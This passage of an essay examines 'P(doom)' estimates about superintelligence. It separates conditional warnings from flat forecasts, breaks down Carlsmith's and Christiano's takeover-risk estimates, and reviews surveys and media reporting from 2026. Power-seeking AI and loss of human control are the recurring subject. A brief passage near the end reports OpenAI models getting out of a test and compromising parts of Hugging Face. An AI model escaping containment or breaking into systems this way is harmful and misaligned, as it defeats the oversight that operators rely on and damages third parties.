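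Here is the same effect with invented numbers for AI. Suppose there is a 40% chance that, by the time companies could build a superintelligence, researchers will have good evidence that they can align it. With that evidence, there is a 90% chance that companies build it and, if they do, a 10% chance that it kills everyone. Without that evidence, there is only a 30% chance that they build it but, if they do, an 80% chance that it kills everyone.

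- The chance of building is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54.
- The overall chance is 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.18.
- The chance if built is 0.18 / 0.54, or about 33%.
- If something forced companies to build it whatever the evidence, the chance of everyone dying would be 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8, or 52%.

Only the 33% belongs in the formula. Multiplying 52% by the 0.54 chance of building would give an overall chance of 28%, when the right answer is 18%.

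The probability that everyone dies if superintelligence is built can also overstate the danger of a careful project. If superintelligence turns out to be easy to make, careless groups will be able to make it, perhaps before alignment research has got very far. The worlds in which somebody builds it would then be more dangerous than average.

Yudkowsky and Soares's long thesis sentence is closer to the forced test, because it already assumes that the builders understand little more than people do now. Their confidence in it should therefore be multiplied by the chance that companies will build superintelligence while they still know that little, which must be lower than the chance that they will ever build it by any method. A date in the condition can have a similar effect. MIRI has warned of an unprecedented catastrophe if somebody develops smarter-than-human AI "this decade", which leaves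 researchers little time to learn how to make it safe.

### Published estimates, step by step

A few people have published the parts of their estimates along with the total. The fullest example is now more than five years old. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, assigned probabilities to six claims about the world by 2070, each on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

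1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans, and understands what it would gain from having power over people (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build it (80%).
3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the unsafe systems seek power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
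5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly that it destroys most of humanity's potential (95%).

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. The first two claims, which together come to 52%, are mostly about whether people could and would want to build such AI. The last four come to about 10%, roughly the chance of catastrophe if they do build it. These two figures correspond only loosely to P(B) and P(D|B), because Carlsmith has no separate step for building and his catastrophe doesn't require anyone to die.

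In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to above 10%, but he did not publish revised probabilities for the individual claims. If he still gave the first two claims a combined probability of 52%, his probability for the last four, given the first two, must have risen above 19%. If he had become certain of the first two, it could have stayed at just over 10%. He may therefore have raised the total because he had come to think AI more dangerous, or only because he had come to expect it sooner.

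A reviewer of Yudkowsky and Soares's book multiplied five steps and arrived at 2.6%:

- Somebody builds superintelligent AI agents (90%).
- Ordinary training fails to align them (30%).
- More sophisticated methods fail as well (30%).
- No near miss leads people to shut the AI down in time (40%).
- The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone (80%).

Without the first step, the probability is 2.9% if advanced AI is built, compared with near-certainty in the book. The reviewer still called a one-in-forty risk insane, and estimated a further chance of about 8% that people will use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment.

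Yudkowsky named the worry about such calculations the "Multiple Stage Fallacy", and Carlsmith discusses it. People are reluctant to give any single step a very high probability, so each extra step lowers the overall probability. Five steps at 90% bring it to 59%, and five steps at 80% to about a third. People also find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier steps have come true. In the reviewer's list, if ordinary training has failed to align a superintelligence, that is evidence that alignment is hard, so the probability that better methods also fail should be higher. Raising it from 30% to 60% doubles the overall probability to 5.2%. If people who had failed twice at alignment were also worse at spotting a near miss, and the fourth step rose to 60%, the overall probability would be 7.8%. Finally, the conclusion can be true even when one of the steps is false.

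Carlsmith tested his figure by regrouping the argument into three steps, of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. He also reworded each claim to say that things would go well, and got about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. He admitted that this was weak reassurance because he was by then used to thinking in terms of the six steps. He added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't involve all six steps. On the other hand, he noted that an argument with few steps can hide how many separate things have to happen. The objection is good reason to distrust the reviewer's 2.6%, but it does not establish the right figure. Carlsmith's central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood, and when he tried low and high values for every step, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

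Christiano's list of estimates from 2023 has no step for building at all. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* sets out its three main totals:

- A 22% chance of an AI takeover. Of this, 15 points come from AI that humans build and 7 from smarter AI that those systems build later.
- A 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of somebody building powerful AI, meaning AI that makes human labour obsolete. Takeover accounts for 11 points, and other causes, such as a more destructive war, for 9.
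- A 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within the same ten years. This adds the 22 points for takeover, the 9 for other deaths, and 15 for failures such as a permanent dystopia.

A journalist could report any of the three probabilities as Christiano's P(doom). None of them is the chance that literally everyone dies, since by "most humans" he meant more than half. The second and third are closer to probabilities conditional on powerful AI being built than to overall probabilities, because their ten-year periods begin when it is built.

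He intended the numbers to account for the efforts people will actually make to prevent disaster. When a commenter asked about a world that made no such effort, he put the chance of takeover by AI that humans build at about 50%, compared with 15% on his list, though he doubted that "no effort" was a coherent possibility. He also warned that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. These figures are old, and *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that by September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

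### What the surveys asked

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. One question, quoted in full in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), asked how likely AI is to wipe out humanity or to strip it of power in a way just as lasting and severe. It set no date or condition. The 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean. For another version with a limit of 100 years, the mean was 14.4%, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of the researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome that bad.

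The organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a version of the first question with the word "unimpeded" added in brackets. The audience's mean answer before the event was 50.5%. The added word makes the question more conditional, because it prompts people to leave out the chance that somebody will step in. But it can't explain the whole difference, because the audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk and answered more than two years after the researchers did.

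*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a more recent survey of AI researchers, in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This is an opinion about what to do, and a person could hold it whether they put the overall chance that AI kills everyone at 2% or 60%.

People who work on AI safety give higher figures. In February 2026, 59 leaders in the field who were due to attend a summit on existential risks estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question specified a date but no condition, and it wasn't limited to AI. Respondents interpreted "disempowerment" differently, and one put the probability of extinction alone below 10%. A commenter complained that the organisers had mostly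 invited people from a single school of thought.

The same respondents gave a median date of 2033 for a 50% chance of AGI, which the survey defined as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Most of them therefore probably think AGI is very likely before 2100. If so, their overall probabilities of disaster are not far below the ones they would give if they assumed AGI will be built. An AI researcher who expects AGI much later could give a lower overall probability without thinking AGI any safer.

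Other surveys include a condition. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of forecasters, many of them junior AI professionals, who estimated how likely human-level AI was to lead to outcomes as bad as extinction. Three-quarters put the probability above 10%. Half of the group expected human-level AI by 2030, but that date doesn't affect their risk estimates, which assume that human-level AI has been built.

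These figures also depend on the format in which people answer. *A major flaw* (2025), a sharp response to *Introducing LEAP*, cites a 2023 survey about human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when respondents gave percentages, but about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times smaller, when they answered in the form "1 in X". Because the format can change answers this much, a gap between 5% and 16% in two surveys is weak evidence of any real difference in belief.

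### The objections to P(doom)

Yudkowsky has asked people to stop using P(doom), a term Arnold once mistakenly thought he had invented. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces a thread in which he says he spent two decades telling people not to trade made-up dates for the arrival of AGI at parties, and they then started trading P(doom) instead.

His first complaint is that "you want action-conditional doom", a probability that depends on what people do. He also objects that two people can give the same number for quite different reasons, as the economist and the lawyer did. He adds that most people have no training in expressing such beliefs as numbers, and that the number has become "some sort of weird astrological sign". Field's survey gives some support to this last complaint. The experts he surveyed tended to see AI either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that they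 can't. Those who thought AGI too far off to worry about also tended to share the "tool" group's other beliefs, such as the belief that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI. These two beliefs need not go together, because the first concerns the chance that AGI is built and the second concerns the chance that it kills everyone if it is built.

In the extract in *Michael Nielsen's notes on existential risk*, the physicist makes a complaint similar to Yudkowsky's first. He grew frustrated with people at AI companies who used "probability of doom" fatalistically, ignoring that their own choices could change the outcome. A company's own P(B) doesn't help it decide whether to build superintelligence, because that decision partly determines P(B). The company needs to know the chance of disaster if it builds and the chance if it doesn't.

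Yudkowsky would rather ask people for "the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction". Commenters found this hard to answer. One asked whose policy he meant, since a UN treaty, an American regulation and a change of heart at the top twenty labs are very different. Another asked whether "prevent" meant cutting the risk to 50%, 10% or zero. A third replied that "replace the hinge" is a good answer to how to fix a door, and nobody needs the probability that it will work. The objection to this was that fixing doors is far easier than predicting the future, and that nobody in 1920 could have named the minimum policy that would stop Germany invading France for the next 50 years.

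Others defended the numbers. One commenter said that they make views clearer and let people check their estimates against one another, as the sums above do. Another said it was reasonable to ask about the probability of an AI takeover, but that the most useful figures are conditional on how hard alignment turns out to be and which safety strategy people adopt. Such figures are a more detailed form of action-conditional doom, so Yudkowsky's first complaint is a reason to improve the numbers rather than abandon them.

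Arnold proposes giving at least two numbers. One is the chance of doom if somebody builds superintelligence soon, under present conditions and with present techniques, and the other is the chance all things considered. He wants to separate how hard superintelligence is to handle from how competently humanity will handle it.

Someone's conditional and overall probabilities don't show how dangerous they think the alternatives are unless they also say how likely the condition is. Suppose someone gives a 90% chance that AI will kill everyone if superintelligence is built soon with present techniques, and a 40% chance overall. If they think there is a 20% chance that it will be built that way, that case contributes 18 percentage points of the 40, and the other 22 must come from the remaining 80% of possibilities. The chance that AI kills everyone in those is then 27.5%, so they think even a slower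 and better-informed approach is very dangerous. If they instead think there is a 40% chance that it will be built that way, that case contributes 36 points and the chance in the remaining possibilities is under 7%, so they think nearly all the danger comes from building superintelligence too soon.

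## What prominent speakers have said, and whether they blur the two forms

A speaker blurs the two forms when listeners can't tell whether they have heard a conditional warning or a flat forecast. The diplomat who accepts the warning, but expects governments to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, makes a good test. If she can't work out from a statement whether she disagrees with it, the speaker or the reporter has blurred the two. This can happen in four ways:

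- A speaker leaves out the condition, as in "AI will kill us all" from somebody who means "if companies build superintelligence with today's methods".
- A speaker slides from "if someone builds it" to "someone is building it", without arguing that the builders will finish.
- A speaker makes a flat forecast and, when challenged, defends only the conditional warning.
- A reporter drops a condition that the speaker gave, or adds one that the speaker didn't.

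A speaker who states both claims plainly isn't blurring them. A cardiologist might warn a patient that he will have a heart attack if he doesn't take his pills, then tell the patient's daughter that her father will probably have one because he has ignored every prescription so far. Leaving out a condition that everyone present can supply isn't blurring either, as with the friend holding the vial of poison.

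### Yudkowsky in 2022 and 2023

Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" post of April 2022 made an unconditional forecast. He told people working on AI safety to try to improve humanity's slim odds of survival, because that would be a more dignified way to die. He published it on April Fools' Day, which made it harder to tell how serious he was. But he assumed that someone would build superintelligence, so a reader who doubts that would know she disagreed with his forecast.

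In March 2023 he wrote an article for TIME that called for a worldwide halt to large training runs. In it he gave the conditional warning that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI, in anything like the circumstances of the time, was that literally everyone would die. The change from his 2022 piece more likely reflects a different audience than renewed hope. His colleagues in 2022 mostly knew the conditional warning already and had to decide how to spend their time, whereas TIME's readers could press governments to stop the work. He makes clear in each piece which claim he is making, so neither blurs the two.

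### MIRI's "currently building"

In August 2025 MIRI reposted *The Problem*, its long statement of the case, on LessWrong under the names of Soares, Yudkowsky and four colleagues. Near the top, MIRI gives a conditional warning in bold that extinction is the expected outcome of building superintelligence with anything like current methods. In the next sentence, it claims without an "if" that research labs "are currently building tech that is likely to cause human extinction", and calls this a conclusion that should lead to a rapid policy response.

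The second claim follows from the first only if the labs finish, their methods are still much like today's when they do, and nobody stops them. MIRI would be "uncomfortable ruling out" AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if that were still two decades away. But this concerns what the labs could achieve. Of the document's five key points, one is that AI won't stop at the human level, three are about why superintelligence would be dangerous, and the last is that governments can avert the catastrophe. The diplomat could agree with all five and still deny that the labs are building something likely to kill everyone.

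In MIRI's defence, "is building" does not imply that the labs will finish, just as a man who is building a boat may never complete it. On that reading, the sentence means only that the technology would probably kill everyone if the labs finished it, which is the conditional warning. MIRI also puts the sentence in quotation marks, as a conclusion for the rest of the document to support, but the rest of the document supports the conditional version. MIRI does slide slightly from "if" to "is building" here, and adding "unless governments stop them" would have fixed it.

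A few paragraphs later, MIRI quotes Hinton's estimate of a 10% risk within 20 years and his April 2024 remark that he thought the risk was above 50%. Both are estimates of the overall risk, so they are poorly suited as evidence for a conditional warning.

### Interviews in 2025

In August 2025 Soares told a journalist "We've run out of time" to put sufficient technical safeguards in place. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025) treats this as a sign that he and others are drifting towards fatalism. But if the two forms are blurred here, the journalist blurred them, because Soares's remark is about how superintelligence would turn out if companies built it soon and leaves open whether they will. The article describes raising the alarm as all that is left to do, and that would be pointless if nobody could stop the companies.

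Steven Levy interviewed Yudkowsky and Soares for WIRED the following month, shortly before their book came out. He asked whether they expected superhuman AI to kill them personally, and both said yes. Levy wrote that the subtitle, *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, should have "will" in place of "would", because even they don't believe that the world will do what is needed to prevent it. That change turns a conditional warning into a flat forecast, but none of the three blurs the two forms here. Levy made the change openly and supplied the missing premise, that nobody will stop the builders, so a reader can accept the book's claim and reject his.

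The Spectator's *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence* (2025) prints an unattributed quotation under its headline and opens with a story about Yudkowsky, so a reader may take the words for his. They are from Soares, speaking by video call. His best guess was that a child born today is more likely to die because of AI than to finish high school. This forecast is unconditional, and it implies a high probability. If he meant dying before the age of graduation, and 85% of the children AI doesn't kill will graduate, the chance that AI kills a child before that age must be above about 46%, since 0.46 ≈ 0.85 × 0.54.

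At the end of the same article, Soares gives the conditional warning that "we'll just die" if people rush ahead and build superintelligence with "anything remotely like" present knowledge and abilities. The writer adds that this isn't inevitable. Soares states both claims plainly, and the magazine reports both, although the editors chose the unconditional one for display. He did leave out a condition when he said that countries should be prepared, as a last resort, to bomb data centres "because otherwise you die", but the condition is clear from the context, because he was talking about data centres where somebody was about to build a superintelligence. The article also quotes an old remark of Altman's that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. That is also worded as an unconditional forecast, though he can hardly have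 meant it as a considered estimate.

NPR interviewed Soares in the same month. In the version on Michigan Public's site (2025), the headline says that doomers warn the apocalypse "is nigh", with no condition attached. The condition appears in the picture caption below, where Soares says that time is running out to stop it.

Some of the book's critics have dropped the condition altogether. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* describes Yudkowsky and Soares as believing that research "will inevitably produce superintelligent machines" that will inevitably kill everyone. The second half of that summary is nearly right, but the first half is wrong. The review goes on to describe their plan for an international ban, and people don't usually propose to ban something they think is inevitable. The computer scientist Cal Newport, also a critic, keeps the condition in *Why Are We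 Talking About Superintelligence?*, where he summarizes what Yudkowsky told the interviewer Ezra Klein as the claim that we are all doomed "once such systems exist".

### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's figure

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. He had joined Anthropic only in July, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). In seven posts, Coxon accused both companies of racing towards a self-improving superintelligence and of "gambling with our lives".

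Colleagues and reporters quoted his third post most. In it he wrote that the people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out, and that many executives who sound calmer in the press are afraid in private. He was reporting what other people believe, and he gave a date but no probability or condition.

Other posts in the thread supply what is missing. In the second, Coxon treats it as nearly settled that superhuman AI will be built, saying that these "will soon be superhuman systems" and that progress isn't slowing. In the sixth he is hopeful about agreements between American labs and says that preventing a global race may take a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities. In the last he asks other researchers whether they want to start training a superintelligence "without a rigorous understanding of its mind", which is close to the condition in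 Yudkowsky and Soares's long thesis sentence. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), he told CNN the next evening that he was scared not by what AI could do now but by the idea of using it to "make itself more intelligent".

Coxon mildly blurred the two forms by leaving the condition out of his most quoted post and putting it in others. Anyone who read all seven posts could tell that he thought the danger came from superintelligence and that people could still avoid it, but many people on X see one post at a time.

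Evan Hubinger replied within an hour and a half that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put his own estimate of the chance at ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic was trying its best, but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem.

He almost certainly meant the chance that AI *will* kill everyone, although "it" could strictly refer to the chance that AI *could*. On the likely reading, his figure is an unconditional forecast. It has a deadline, an outcome and a rough probability, and takes into account whatever he expects companies and governments to do. In a later post he wrote that "the risk from present models is low", and that his worry was superintelligence, which might arise when AI builds smarter versions of itself. That process, he wrote, "is happening faster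 than we thought". Gaydio, a British radio station, quoted these words, and Red Hot Cyber, an Italian security site, states that he wrote them afterwards as a clarification.

In the later post, Hubinger explained which AI he was afraid of, without withdrawing his flat 10% forecast or making it conditional. In the notation of the earlier sections, he thinks that nearly all of P(D) comes from cases in which somebody builds superintelligence, so P(D|not B) is small, at least if "not B" means a world with only today's models. He didn't publish the two numbers behind his claim, but he stated it plainly enough that the diplomat would know she disagreed with him.

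### What their colleagues agreed to

Other people at the companies made statements over the next few days, and several are harder to classify than Hubinger's. Anna Wang, also at Anthropic, said that no viable scientific plan yet existed for the risks of AI that improves itself. This claim is only about alignment, so someone who expects a ban could accept it. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said that he didn't know his probabilities for literal extinction, but that "at the current frankly terrifying pace" humanity would need luck to find the narrow path between the bad outcomes. His claim is conditional on that pace, and he gave no number. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. This resembles MIRI's "currently building", but "could" makes it a much weaker claim, and the diplomat need not object.

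Amodei told CNN on 13 September, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." As paddo points out, the agreement seems to cover the danger and not the remedy. Coxon had raised a temporary ban, while Amodei had published an essay the day before in which pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Even on the danger, it's unclear how much Amodei accepted, because Coxon had claimed that AI people are afraid, that superhuman AI is close, that the companies are behaving irresponsibly and that coordination could work. Agreeing with a person rather than a specific claim lets a speaker sound frank without committing himself to a conditional warning or a forecast. This isn't one of the four kinds of blurring, but it would leave the diplomat just as unsure which claim the speaker accepts.

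### Christiano's two claims

On 9 September Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation and explained why in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026). His conditional warning has two steps. He expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if "we build superintelligence without more robust alignment", and he adds, "If that happens then most people could die." He is confident about the first step ("I expect") but not the second ("could"). Someone can disagree with either step, or accept both and think that nobody will build superintelligence without better alignment.

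In a footnote, he puts the overall risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% for the coming year and 15% for the coming three years. These are not chances of extinction. He adds that the numbers express his subjective beliefs and roughly how big he thinks the problem is, and that he has no model that would make them precise or stable. He expects the condition to be met soon because, by his own very uncertain forecast, AI might take over AI research completely within several months to several years, and the resulting acceleration could produce superintelligence.

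Of the statements from that week, Christiano's separates the two forms most clearly. But his condition depends on the word "superintelligence", which he doesn't define. The first commenter under the post asked, "what does 'superintelligence' mean", and OpenAI's critics might define it quite differently from its marketing department.

### What reporters did with the condition

Most established outlets correctly reported Hubinger's figure without a condition, since he gave none. Typical examples are CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Both join "chance" to "could", which is odd if taken literally, because a lottery ticket certainly could win even though its chance of winning is tiny. Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Scientific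 American, 2026) avoids the problem by reporting that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%.

The BBC's report put the Anthropic researcher's remark about the low risk from existing models in its second sentence. Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) reproduces part of the report, whose wording also appears on the Bahraini site GDN Online. Putting the remark early is good practice, because readers who know that he doesn't fear today's chatbots can work out that the danger depends on someone building a different kind of AI.

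Other reports added a condition. Thairath's *Anthropic Researcher Warns Over 10% Chance AI Could Exterminate All Humans* (2026), which credits the BBC, begins by reporting a chance above 10% "if development continues without controls". Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (2026), on the San Francisco site SFist, has an unconditional headline, but its summary adds "without proper safeguards". Hubinger stated neither condition. Adding them makes him sound less worried than he is, though the editors may have meant to be careful. His 10% already includes the chance that somebody introduces controls. Suppose he thinks this is as likely as not, and that controls would bring the risk down to 2%. He must then think the risk without controls is 18% for the overall risk to be 10%. A reader of Thairath would put the risk without controls at a little over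 10%, and would expect the overall risk to be lower.

Small changes in wording also made some reports of Hubinger's claim less accurate. The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) gives his "within the next decade" in the article, but the line below the headline reads "within the decade", which could mean by 2030. Red Hot Cyber reports him as saying that the percentage "will exceed 10% within the next decade", as if the risk were now lower and he expected it to rise. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes him accurately but then paraphrases "not clearly on track" to solve alignment as not being on a path to a solution at all.

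Forlini (2026), *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, quotes Coxon's sentence about what people in the industry believe, but its headline presents the belief and the date as his own. Coxon clearly shares the fear, since he also wrote that no other human activity is as dangerous, but he didn't offer 2030 as his own forecast. The Associated Press softened his sentence instead. Its report, carried in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), changes "the people building AI" to "some working on AI development" and "kill us all" to "threaten human life". Zeteo's editors promised nine experts warning that AI could kill everyone "Very Soon", though Hubinger had spoken of a decade and Wolfe had given neither a date nor a probability of extinction.

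The headline of Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) includes "(if the worst fears come true)". This phrase restates the claim instead of adding a condition, because the worst fear is that AI kills us all. A condition has to name something that could happen without the catastrophe, such as a company building superintelligence.

Outlets that quoted Christiano at length generally kept his condition, and Axios printed both of his "if" sentences in full. The headline of Semafor's report by Chivers, however, describes AI pioneers reaffirming a warning of human extinction. Christiano warned of losing control, with most people possibly dying, so the headline enlarges the outcome and leaves out the condition. 凤凰网's *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Business Insider, has a headline to the effect that losing control of AI would be catastrophic and most people could die.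 The headline keeps his second condition but drops the first, which the article gives in a slightly different form, "if we fail to build superintelligence with stronger alignment". Taken literally, that condition would also be met if nobody built superintelligence, the one case Christiano meant to exclude. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) uses a label for him that fits people with either the conditional or the unconditional belief.

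### Soares and Christiano in the autumn of 2026

On a podcast in October with Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic, Soares said he hadn't paid into his retirement account for about ten years. Thompson asked whether he thought there was more than a 50% chance that humans wouldn't be around in ten years. Soares answered that it looked to him like "more than 50% that we don't have a decade at this point." Later he said, "I don't think it's inevitable."

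The two remarks are compatible, because a chance above 50% can be well short of 100%, and because what people do can still change it. Soares wasn't retreating to a weaker claim under pressure, since he said at the same time that he does everything he can to prevent that outcome. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, also reports that Soares likened his confidence to playing chess against the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen, where he'd be sure of the result but not of which piece would deliver checkmate. That certainty can only concern what happens once humanity faces a superintelligence. If he were also certain that humanity will face one, his overall figure would be close to 100%. Gioino doesn't separate the outcome of such a conflict from the chance that it happens, so a hurried reader could conclude that Soares is sure everyone will die.

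The headline combines two parts of the conversation. According to it, Soares doesn't save because he is an "AI kills all humans guy", a phrase he used to explain that he worries about extinction rather than unemployment. Taken alone, "AI kills all humans" has no condition. But an unconditional forecast is the right kind of reason not to save for retirement, because that decision depends on the overall chance of being alive to spend the money, and the chance of extinction if advanced AI is built isn't enough to settle it. Soares is clear on each point, and the slight blurring comes from how the headline presents them.

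In September, Christiano put the risk for the next year at 4%. In November, he said on a podcast that the world was looking at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He said that the risk would be significantly higher than 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions, and that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slowed down.

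The headline gives only the 10% and makes it sound firmer than Christiano did, since "more like 10% than 1%" just says which order of magnitude is closer. Constantin's article keeps the conditional part. Christiano was careful to say that his one in three depends on the industry not slowing down, while his 10% doesn't. Dividing 10% by a third to get a 30% chance that superintelligence takes over if someone builds it within the year would therefore mix two different situations.

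### Blurring, or answers to different questions?

Someone who thinks these speakers blur the two forms can point out that the short, widely shared version of the claim tends to omit the condition, which tends to appear in a later post, a footnote or the end of an interview. They can also argue that campaigners have a motive to blur, since an unconditional forecast frightens the public and a conditional warning is easier to defend against critics. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* names Yudkowsky as one of those whose product is panic about AI. And if a reviewer can finish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* believing that it presents superintelligence as inevitable, perhaps the book wasn't clear enough.

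The motive fits some speakers badly. According to Forlini, Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned, shortly before the company was due to go public, and Hubinger published his figure while still working there. Reason's reviewer had read about the proposed ban, so the reviewer is at least partly responsible for the misreading. More importantly, the pattern doesn't show that anybody switched claims to escape an objection, and none of the statements above is a clear case of that. Hubinger's follow-up post and Soares's "I don't think it's inevitable" come nearest, but neither speaker changed his unconditional forecast.

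The alternative explanation is that people ask these speakers different questions. A journalist writing about retirement wants to know whether we will be here in ten years, which calls for an overall chance, while a senator deciding how to vote on a ban wants to know what would happen without one. Soares gave Thompson an unconditional answer because Thompson asked an unconditional question. The security experts whom Hall interviewed were answering yet another question. Artem Dinaburg of the company Trail of Bits wouldn't predict the future, and talked instead about break-ins that AI agents had already carried out, such as one in July when OpenAI's models got out of a test and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a start-up. He thinks better security practice may be the more attainable place to start, which doesn't conflict with Hubinger's view, since Hubinger also puts the risk from present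 models low.

This explanation works for the interviews, but it doesn't excuse what people wrote unprompted. No question led MIRI to write "currently building" or Coxon to leave the condition out of his third post. Those are the two clearest lapses by speakers in the record, and both are small. Reporters and headline writers changed the claims more often and more substantially. They dropped Christiano's condition, gave Hubinger one he hadn't stated, and attributed other people's beliefs to Coxon.

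## How listeners understand conditional warnings

Even when a reporter keeps the condition, listeners differ over which probability the sentence is about, and many add claims that the speaker never made. Psychologists and linguists have studied for decades how people understand sentences of the form "if A, then C", mostly with examples about cards, cars and lawns. In the warning about superintelligence, A is "someone builds it with anything like current methods" and C is "everyone dies".

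### "Given" and "and"

In *The Meaning(s) of "If"*, Oberauer and Wilhelm (2003) asked people to imagine a pack of 2,000 cards, each with an A or a B on it in red or blue. They told participants how many cards of each kind the pack contained, then asked how likely the sentence "If a card has an A, then it is red" was to be true of ten random cards. In one pack, 900 cards had a red A and 100 had a blue A. In another, 90 had a red A, 10 had a blue A, and the other 1,900 had a B.

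In both packs, 90% of the cards with an A are red. The chance that a random card both has an A and is red is 45% for the first pack (900 in 2,000) but only 4.5% for the second (90 in 2,000). Someone who takes "if" to mean roughly "given that" should therefore trust the sentence equally for both packs, while someone who takes it to mean "and" should trust it far less for the second.

More than 2,000 people did the task online. Of these, 52% gave the sentence exactly the probability they gave for a card being red given that it has an A, and 10% gave it exactly the probability they gave for a red A. The other answers matched neither. In three similar experiments, Evans, Handley and Over (2003, *Conditionals and conditional probability*) found that half the participants judged an "if" sentence by the probability of its second half given its first, and most of the others by the probability of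 both halves being true. Neither team found people following the textbook rule that an "if" sentence is true whenever its first half is false.

A review of the evidence, *Conditionals and testimony* (Collins, Krzyżanowska and colleagues, 2020), found that children of about 12 tend to read "if" as "and". It adds that some adults start with "and" and switch to "given" during an experiment, so some of the adults who answer with "and" may be struggling with the calculation. But *Two meanings of "if"?* (Oberauer, Geiger and colleagues, 2007) tested two other explanations of the "and" answers and ruled both out.

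People with the same beliefs about AI can give very different numbers depending on which of the two readings they use. Suppose a teacher and a nurse both see a 30% chance that someone will build superintelligence with current methods, and an 80% chance that everyone dies if someone does. A pollster asks them how likely it is that "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" is true. The teacher, who reads "if" as "given", says 80%. The nurse, who reads it as "and", says 24% (0.3 × 0.8). They would probably think they disagreed about AI, even though they agree on both the 30% and the 80%.

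Now suppose governments sign a strict treaty, and the teacher and the nurse both lower their estimates of the chance that the AI will be built to 5%. The teacher still gives the warning 80%, but the nurse now gives it 4%. To her, the treaty nearly refutes the warning, even though the people giving the warning were asking for a treaty.

If the nurse sees no other way for AI to kill everyone, her 24% is also her overall probability that it will, P(D). For listeners like her, a conditional warning and an unconditional forecast are almost the same claim. When she hears MIRI say with great confidence that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, she will take MIRI to be just as confident that someone will build it. This may be how Reason's reviewer came to think the book presents superintelligence as inevitable, though careless reading would explain it equally well.

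The plain wording "everyone dies" may also lead people to reject a warning they think is probably right. Oberauer and Wilhelm asked another 2,198 people whether it was true or false that if there is an A on a card, then the card is red. When 90% of the A cards were red, only about a fifth said "true". When half were red, about a tenth did. Most people seem to call such a rule true only if it has almost no exceptions. The teacher, at 80%, might therefore call the book's title false while believing that superintelligence would probably kill him, and a poll that offered only "true" and "false" would group him with people who see no danger. People may be more lenient about an urgent warning than about a rule for cards, as they are with a shout about a vial of poison.

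### "If nobody builds it, we are safe"

In 1971 the linguists Geis and Zwicky noticed that "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you five dollars" invites the listener to conclude that they won't get five dollars if they don't mow the lawn. They called this conditional perfection, because the listener "perfects" an "if" into an "if and only if". A listener who does the same with "If anyone builds superintelligence, AI will kill everyone" concludes that if nobody builds it, AI won't kill everyone.

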